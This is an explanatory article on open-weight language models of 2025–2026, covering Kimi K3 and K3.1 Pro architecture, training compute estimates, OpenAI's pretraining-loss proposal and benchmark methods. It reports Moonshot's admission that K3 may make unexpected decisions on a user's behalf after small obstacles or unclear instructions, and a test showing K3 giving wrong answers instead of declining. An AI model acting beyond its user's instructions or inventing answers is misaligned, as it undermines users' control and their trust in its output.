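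Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025. The largest version can either answer immediately or reason first, and Alibaba reported that it beat R1 on many tests with about a third of the parameters. Alibaba released both this version and the smaller Qwen3 models under the Apache licence.

In July Moonshot brought open models to a trillion parameters with Kimi K2. Very large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can force engineers to restart from an earlier copy of the model. *Kimi K2* (2025) credits a new training algorithm, MuonClip, with preventing any spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens of training. The algorithm scales down the weights that relate tokens to one another whenever the scores they produce grow too large. K2 answered without long reasoning, but K2 Thinking, a reasoning version released in November, could take 200 to 300 steps with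 tools such as web search before answering.

Between the two, on 5 August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI stores most of its weights at about half a byte each. OpenAI reported that this model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed reasoning models. It was the best American open model of the summer, but the newest models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were stronger.

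### Four leaders in seven months

The lead changed hands quickly in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January and K2.6 on 20 April, according to the list of models in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). K2.5 was the same size as K2 but could also read images, and Moonshot trained it to split a task into parts and run several copies of itself on them at once. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 moved narrowly ahead of K2.5.

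K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out within days of one another in late April. All three have at least a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis ranked K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first among open models, with V4 Pro just behind. By July, Z.ai had regained the lead with GLM-5.2.

The April preview of V4 Pro scored only 12.8 on DeepSWE, the software engineering test, while the finished version of 13 August scored 62.7, according to *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. A preview's results can therefore be a poor guide to the finished model's performance, even when the name stays the same.

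### Kimi K3 and the wait for the weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China) and promised to release the weights by 27 July, which it did. Before the weights were out, Interconnects called K3 clearly the strongest open model ever released, stating that it assumed Moonshot would keep its promise. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts K3 six points ahead of GLM-5.2, the next-highest open model, on the Artificial Analysis index.

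K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that open developers had spent two years improving post-training and long reasoning, while most of their largest models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot instead went back to making the underlying model bigger.

Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models then available to the public, and listed two faults in K3. The quality of its answers can become very unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. K3 may also make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it encounters a small obstacle or an unclear instruction, which Moonshot attributes to training on long and difficult tasks. The company advises users to write stricter instructions to prevent this.

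Alibaba announced in the same week that it would publish Qwen3.8, and released the weights on 13 August. 吕 notes that this was the first model Alibaba opened from its largest class, Max. It had kept the earlier ones for customers of its cloud service. Qwen3.8 has almost as many parameters as K3 but did not overtake it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro overtook K3 in September with far fewer parameters. Xiaomi reused the base models of MiMo V2.5 and spent much more on reinforcement learning.

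DeepSeek aimed for a low price with V4.1 Flash, which activates 16 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V4 Pro. It released one version in September and an improved one, labeled 1017, in October.

### How Kimi K3 works

K3 and K3.1 Pro share most of their design. Both represent each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and pass it through 93 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Moonshot AI changed both parts from the standard design, mostly to reduce the computing resources needed for a very large model and very long texts.

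In 92 of the 93 layers, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts:

1. A router scores 896 experts for the token and selects 16.
2. The layer compresses the token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and sends it to those 16. The experts sit on different chips, so this halves the data the chips exchange. It also halves the size of the experts.
3. The layer combines the experts' results, expands them back to 7,168 numbers and adds the output of two shared experts that process every token.

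The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card imply that the experts, 896 in each layer, hold about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about half of the 104 billion active parameters belong to the selected experts, and the rest are in parts that every token passes through.

Routers tend to favour a few experts early in training, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Moonshot evens out the load by setting each expert's share directly from the spread of the router's scores, so engineers do not have to tune a separate correction.

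The attention part is harder to make efficient. In ordinary attention, each token produces three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model multiplies its query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into percentages, and uses these as weights to average the values. This lets the model use information from the exact noun that "it" refers to, however far back that noun is. But a text of N tokens needs about N²/2 of these comparisons, or 500 billion for a million tokens, and the model repeats them many times in each layer. It must also keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory.

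K3 therefore uses linear attention in 69 of its layers. These layers store what they have read in fixed-size tables, each with 128 rows and 128 columns, rather than keeping a separate record of each token. In the simplest form of linear attention, the model multiplies each new key by its value and adds the result to the table S. It reads from the table by multiplying it with a query. The amount of computation per token then stays the same however long the text gets.

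Simple addition has an obvious flaw, because old facts never go away. If a novel places a character in Beijing and later moves her to Shanghai, the table holds both cities, and the model reads out a blend. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), corrects the table in three steps for each token with key k and value v:

1. Fade: multiply each row of S by its own factor α between 0 and 1, which the model chooses according to the token.
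2. Look up: read what the faded table already holds for the key, r = Sᵀk.
3. Correct: add only the difference, S + βk(v − r)ᵀ, where β between 0 and 1 sets how strongly to overwrite.

Suppose the table holds the value 1 for a key after fading, and the new value is 4. Simple addition would give 5, while KDA gives 4 if β is 1 and 2.5 if β is one half. Fading also gives the model a rough measure of how long ago it read something, since older entries have faded more times, so K3 needs no other marker of word order.

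A KDA table with 128 rows can keep at most 128 keys fully apart, and beyond that the stored facts start to interfere with one another. K3 therefore follows every three KDA layers with one layer of full attention, which can look up any single token, and adds one more full-attention layer at the end. These 24 full-attention layers use DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. If all 93 layers worked this way, a text of a million tokens would take up about 105 gigabytes of memory on each chip. With 24 it takes up about 27 gigabytes, and the KDA tables add only 54 megabytes.

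Moonshot also changed how the layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to one running total, so later layers receive a mixture of everything before them. K3 saves a summary after each block of 12 layers, and every layer computes its own weighted mixture of the summaries. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement.

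Much of this comes from published work by others. Raschka finds essentially the same compressed experts in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Interconnects traces KDA to Gated DeltaNet, a design introduced in late 2024 that the Allen Institute for AI also used in an OLMo model. Moonshot first tried KDA in Kimi Linear, an experimental model with 48 billion parameters. KDA cut that model's memory use by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times as fast on inputs of a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

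Moonshot claims that changes in design and training together gave K3 about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency, meaning the improvement a model gets from a given amount of compute. Only Moonshot has the training runs needed to check this.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had already passed MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the Artificial Analysis index, but would lead the open models only once people could download it. Until then, MiMo-V2.6-Pro remained the strongest model that anyone could run on their own machines.

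Like K3, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot rounds up to "3T-class." It can take in about a million tokens of text, images and earlier work at once.

Only the 24 full-attention layers changed in design. Raschka explains that they now use sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in a trial version of V3 in September 2025. A small added component, the indexer, quickly scores earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one. The layer then compares the current token with at most 2,048 of them, or one in 512 in a text of the maximum length. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the unselected tokens stay in memory so that the indexer can select them for the next token. If the indexer leaves out a relevant passage, the layer cannot use it for the current token.

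The larger change was in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company used substantially more compute for post-training than it had for K3. The reinforcement learning covered programming, 3D modelling and financial research, among other fields. It follows the principle DeepSeek published with R1, but here an attempt can be a long task in which the model writes files, runs programs and reacts to the results. Moonshot had to build isolated test computers for these attempts and check that the tasks were sound.

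On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from about 56% to 61%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line, it reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot changed both the attention layers and the training, so these results do not show how much each change contributed. The training probably accounts for most of the gain, since sparse attention mainly saves computation.

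Moonshot also describes a test in which K3.1 Pro built a simulation of human walking from an open anatomical model with 402 muscle components. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but after 167 rounds of work it walked for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot chose this example, so it indicates what kind of work the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, and IT之家 (2026) says that support began the day the weights came out.

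### Releases from outside China

In April 2026, all ten of the highest-scoring open models came from China, according to Artificial Analysis. The two best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Both were small compared with the trillion-parameter models at the top. Mistral Large 3, the largest European release, had come out only in December 2025 and was already outside the top ten.

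American companies then published larger models. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, before K3 came out. Interconnects considered it strong but not at K3's level. By October Reflection had published Beam 1.0, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model. Nvidia updated the mid-sized Nemotron the same autumn with a 120-billion-parameter version that runs on a powerful laptop. It is strong for its size but not a candidate for the most capable open model.

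Meta's position depends on whether promised releases count. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal machines, and said it would also release the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Interconnects had ranked the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, below GLM-5.2 in July, so the flagship would have been a strong American release but probably not the leading open model.

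*K2-Horizon* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that its largest model was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most tests of programming and agent work when it was released. The model, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, has 375 billion parameters and activates 23 billion. The comparison seems to leave out K3. The paper puts GLM-5.2 far ahead of every other open model on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, but Moonshot's model card for K3, citing Artificial Analysis, gives K3 23.4 and GLM-5.2 20.9. K2-Horizon may well lead the models it was compared with, but it would still be behind the best ones available.

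Amazon's Ergo, the most recent American contender, narrowly leads the American open models on agent tasks but did not displace K3.1 Pro.

### The leader in early December

Tencent launched Hy4 in the same week that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, but neither Hy4 nor Ergo has taken the lead. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports on a comparison by Raschka that includes Ergo and counts a model as open only once its weights are published. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model in that comparison as of 3 December.

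Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newer flagship, would be a candidate for the lead among open-weight models if Alibaba published its weights, as it did with Qwen3.8. In late November it ranked well above K3.1 Pro when users compared models on building websites, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

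## Parameter counts and training compute

The largest open-weight language model of the early 2020s was Google's Switch-C, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. Google described it in January 2021 and later published the weights. Although it was already weak by the standards of 2023, no major open release matched its size until DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Switch-C uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each token, because each expert layer has 2,048 experts and the router sends a token to just one of them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, the Google researchers who built it, estimate that it does about a seventh as much arithmetic per passage of text as T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion parameters. A dense model with roughly 1.5 billion parameters would do about as much as Switch-C. They also trained Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters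 but does about seven times as much arithmetic per passage. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a test with questions about Wikipedia passages, Switch-XXL answered 89.6% of the questions exactly right and Switch-C 87.7%. Google trained Switch-C only to fill gaps in text, with no post-training for conversation, so it is of little use until someone fine-tunes it.

LLaMA-13B, by contrast, did better than its size suggested. It beat GPT-3 on most of the common-sense tests and scored 46.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, which has thirteen times as many parameters.

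Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain any difference between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Moonshot AI reported 43.5% for K3, and its later table, which IT之家 reprinted, gives K3.1 Pro 51.1%. With tools such as web search, the score rose from 56% to 70%. Some other changes between the two tables mean little. The Program Bench score fell from 77.8 to 31.5, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable also fell by more than 20 points between versions, so the scoring has probably changed. On Agent Arena, which Moonshot does not run, K3 was 0.9% better than the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better, based on more than 17,500 working sessions.

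scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, sees at most two changes in the pace of AI progress over about five years. The first came with reasoning models in 2024 and the second, less certain, with models that work well as agents in late 2025. The author attributes neither to model size.

Total parameters still matter, though. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Moonshot held training compute fixed and increased the number of experts. Prediction error kept falling, even though each token still used the same amount of arithmetic. Moonshot therefore used 384 experts per layer in K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept eight active. More experts can store more knowledge but need more memory.

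### Memory and running cost

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs. At 16 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes and would fill the memory of 40 Nvidia H200s, widely used data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. At four bits, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill ten chips.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so compression means rounding every weight to the nearest one. Rounding a finished model usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Moonshot AI avoided much of this loss with K3 by rounding the weights throughout post-training, so that the model adapted to the rounded values. The format it used also stores a shared scale for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the model's total size to about 1.5 terabytes.

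The compute needed to run a model depends more on its active parameters than on its total parameters. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter. K3.1 Pro needs about 208 billion FLOP per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion, so K3.1 Pro does about a quarter of the arithmetic despite having seven times as many total parameters.

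The chips must also read the active weights from memory for each new token, which is about 52 gigabytes for K3.1 Pro at four bits. A host can reduce the amount read per token by processing many customers' tokens together, because a weight that several tokens need is read only once. If the router chose experts at random, 64 tokens processed together would use about two thirds of the 896 experts in a layer. A host with thousands of customers therefore uses nearly the whole model at once, while someone running it for themselves must pay for enough memory to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 4% of them at a time.

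Prices follow active parameter counts only loosely. K3.1 Pro uses 6.5 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Moonshot charges about 17 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for output. K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same number of active parameters, but Moonshot launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens and K3.1 Pro at $10.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made it standard in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The six comes from three steps that the computer repeats for every token:

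1. It runs the model forward to predict the next token, which takes two FLOP per parameter, as in ordinary use.
2. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each intermediate result contributed to the error, which takes another two.
3. It uses those results to calculate how to change each weight, which takes two more.

The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with each other in the attention layers. This adds only about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but it adds more when a developer trains on very long texts.

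The estimate for BLOOM is 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B it is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta published. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so the estimate for its 14.8 trillion training tokens is 3.3 × 10^24. The table compares these estimates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test on which guessing scores about 25%. The developers reported the scores for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

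| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | — |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | — |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | — |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (2024) | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 25% |
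| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

Compute predicts scores better than parameter count does in the first five rows of the table, where the models with the least compute scored at chance or predate the test. It predicts scores very poorly in the later rows. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and K2 scored higher still with slightly less compute than V3.

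These estimates can be checked against hardware use. Meta disclosed that training Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million chip-hours. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's top speed, assumed that training ran at 40% of that speed, and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the formula's result. The two methods differ more for Llama 3 70B, giving 6.3 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither gap is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold difference.

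Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% range of 0.8 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25. For the first Mistral Large, it worked from a press report that training cost less than 20 million euros and assumed a rental price per chip. Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's files, so only the number of training tokens has to be taken from the developer.

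The amount of text in a token also varies between models, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a Korean model, gives 12.5 trillion training tokens and estimates that other developers' tokenizers would have cut the same text into more than 15 trillion. 6ND still gives the right compute for each model if D is that model's own token count. But because Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token, training on that text took at least a sixth less arithmetic than it would have with the other tokenizers.

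### Did Kimi K3 pass 10^25 FLOP?

The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute as a threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters reaches it after training on about 16 trillion tokens, or 10^25 / (6 × 104 billion).

Neither Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 nor the abstract of its technical report gives a token count. If Moonshot had used the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* reports for the earlier model, K3's training compute would have been 9.7 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. But Z.ai used 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3. Thirty trillion would put K3 at 1.9 × 10^25, so it very probably passed the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro is less certain, because DeepSeek says it trained the model on "more than" 32 trillion tokens, and the model would reach 10^25 at about 34 trillion.

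K3 probably took less compute to pretrain than Llama 3.1 405B had two years earlier, even though K3 is a much stronger model. To match Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed to train K3 on about 61 trillion tokens, far more than Alibaba used for Qwen3.

### Model size and data

One reason compute and capability come apart is that a developer can divide the same compute badly between model size and text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their prediction error, or loss:

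L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. To get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

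DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the formula, Chinchilla's penalty for size is 0.03 higher than Gopher's (0.08 versus 0.05), but its penalty for data is 0.09 lower (0.16 versus 0.25). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60%.

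BLOOM's developers, who began training just before this result came out, used only two tokens per parameter. The same compute could have trained a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The formula also explains much of LLaMA-13B's success. It predicts nearly the same loss for GPT-3 (2.00) and LLaMA-13B (2.02), although LLaMA-13B used a quarter of the compute. The comparison is rough because the developers used different texts and tokenizers, and because DeepMind had fitted the constants imprecisely, as Besiroglu and colleagues later found. Their corrected version still supports about 20 tokens per parameter.

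Developers now go far beyond that ratio. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, which, as with LLaMA, keeps the model cheap to run. DeepMind derived its rule from dense models, so it doesn't give the best ratio for a mixture of experts. The rule also doesn't account for differences in text quality, though much of the work in training a model now goes into choosing and rewriting the text. About 70% of Motif 3's training text came from data that Nvidia had already prepared and published, and Motif's compute figure does not include the compute Nvidia used to prepare it.

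### Better methods

Researchers also find ways to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

DeepSeek's models improved faster than that. DeepSeek-V2 came out four months after DeepSeek LLM 67B, used about a quarter more training compute and raised the GPQA Diamond score from chance level to 42%. It also outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which used about twenty times as much compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Between its two models, DeepSeek switched from a dense model to a mixture of experts, increased the training data from 2 to 8.1 trillion tokens and changed its post-training, so the score cannot show how much each change contributed.

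The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B is more informative, because DeepSeek tested both models before post-training. V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU and Llama scored 84.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, V3 scored 61.6% and Llama scored 49.0%. V3 was therefore already ahead after pretraining. At the usual pace of progress, the five months between the releases would reduce the training compute needed by only about a third, so most of the difference probably comes from Meta's choice of a dense design and the selection of training text.

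Moonshot's Attention Residuals, which let K3's layers draw on summaries of earlier layers, matched a standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3 and lists this method among the changes that produced it.

### Post-training and distillation

The 6ND formula covers only pretraining, but leaving out later training hardly mattered until 2025. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours of extra training, about 5% of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. That was enough to raise the model from good to among the best in the world at mathematics.

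The share has grown since. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to reproduce what they could do. Training and testing used 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run programs safely. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts before it can train on them. Writing takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so long attempts use a lot of compute even when they fail. Moonshot has published no total for this work. K3.1 Pro added more of it, but 6ND would give K3 and K3.1 Pro the same figure.

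Moonshot's use of teachers is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared distillation with applying reinforcement learning directly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47% of the AIME 2024 problems after DeepSeek trained it with R1's reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The distilled model needed much less computing than R1, but it could not have existed without R1's training. Epoch AI similarly says that the compute for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model distilled from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, implicitly includes Pro's.

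Outsiders usually cannot tell how much a model learned from another company's model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weak results in cyber security and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. They could equally mean that Moonshot trained K3 more heavily on other subjects, so they are weak evidence in the dispute over whether Chinese developers copy American models.

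### OpenAI's proposal to compare pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss, which falls with better data and methods as well as more compute. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

The measure is log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on code from the company's internal codebase. A newer model reached about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct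 next token a probability of 37%, and the newer model 47%.

Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which. He wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements until they can monitor their models better.

OpenAI itself lists several weaknesses. Different developers train and test on different data. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the counterpart of the 1.69 in DeepMind's formula. Long reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

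OpenAI's figures illustrate the last weakness. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and reasoning. Among open-weight models, K3 and K3.1 Pro would raise the same problem. K3.1 Pro is clearly better, but Moonshot built it on K3 without repeating the pretraining, so their pretraining loss should be nearly identical.

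Both thezvi and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raise the other main objection, that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another cuts it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The first has a lower loss per token, but both have a total loss of 200 and predict the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that its graph may not correct for this.

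Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. For other developers, Microsoft suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which would give the two models in the example the same score. This measure, bits per byte, would correct for differences between tokenizers but not for the effects of post-training.

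Open-weight models would be the easiest to include if the developer also publishes the version from before post-training, as DeepSeek did with V3 and Moonshot did with K2. OpenAI could then run such a model on its private code without asking anyone, and other researchers could test it on their own text. Hindustan Times notes that it is unclear whether the developers of open-weight models would accept a limit.

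## Benchmark scores, secret tests and user votes

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, so people usually use benchmarks to compare finished models. The results depend on the choice of tasks and how the tester runs them. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models on some benchmarks and is far behind on others.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer, in fields such as system administration, data processing and security. Artificial Analysis runs it in three steps:

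1. A harness, the software that connects the model to the computer, gives the model a task. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and so on for up to 500 steps.
2. A separate, isolated computer runs the task's own tests on the result. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.
3. The model makes three attempts at each task, and its score is the share of the 198 attempts that succeeded.

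Researchers call this share pass@1, the chance of success in a single try. Some tables also give pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. In Moonshot's own results table, reprinted by IT之家, K3.1 Pro averages 29.8% per attempt on ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, and scores 39.0% on pass@5.

A program cannot check every kind of answer, so testers often use another language model as a judge. For HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to compare each answer with the correct one. Business reports are harder to judge, and a judge may give higher scores to reports written in the style of its own model family. Artificial Analysis therefore divides the judging of these reports among three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

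The scoring rule can also hide a change for the worse. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 scored +18, compared with +6 for K2.6. K3 got 46% of the questions right, up from 33%. But it answered 51% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining, up from 39%, so it was more likely to make something up when it didn't know the answer.

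### Why developers' scores differ from independent ones

Most current models let the user choose how much the model reasons. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Developers usually publish the result for the highest setting. Moonshot did so for every model in its table, which treats its rivals equally, but a customer who chooses a cheaper setting gets weaker performance than the table shows.

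Tools make a similar difference. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, K3.1 Pro scores 72.8% without tools and 92.7% with them. The format of a document also matters. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, consists of questions about long professional documents. Surge AI gives each model the original file, whereas Artificial Analysis gives it extracted text and page images. The two also use different judges, and Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable.

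These are some of the results Moonshot published for K3.1 Pro, in per cent:

| Benchmark | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 93.9 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
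| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 51.1 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 42.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 21.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 15.7 |

K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are level on Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3.1 Pro scored 0.7 percentage points lower, but each of the 66 tasks counts for 1.5 points, so the gap is about half a task. A different choice of tasks could easily have moved either score by five points. Artificial Analysis got 67% for K3.1 Pro in its own run and placed it first.

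The gap of 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science is far too large to be an accident of this kind. The benchmark's 70 tasks come from real research in fields such as biology, physics and engineering. Artificial Analysis measured 34% for K3.1 Pro and 63% for GPT-6 Astra, each about four or five points below Moonshot's figure. On HLE-Diamond it measured 37% for K3.1 Pro, close to Moonshot's 39.4%, but 68% for Opus 5.5, seven points above Moonshot's figure. So Moonshot's scores for its own model hold up fairly well, but its table understates Opus's lead on HLE-Diamond.

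Moonshot also decided which benchmarks to publish. The full table has 47 rows, eight of them for Moonshot's internal tests. K3.1 Pro comes first or joint first in 13 of the 25 rows on agent work, where models can generally use tools, but in only one of the nine on reasoning, knowledge and images. Some rivals have no score in several of these rows, so the count slightly overstates how well K3.1 Pro does against them. But Moonshot did publish the results that make its model look bad, and they fit the overall pattern that K3.1 Pro is very good at working with tools and weaker when it has to rely on its own knowledge.

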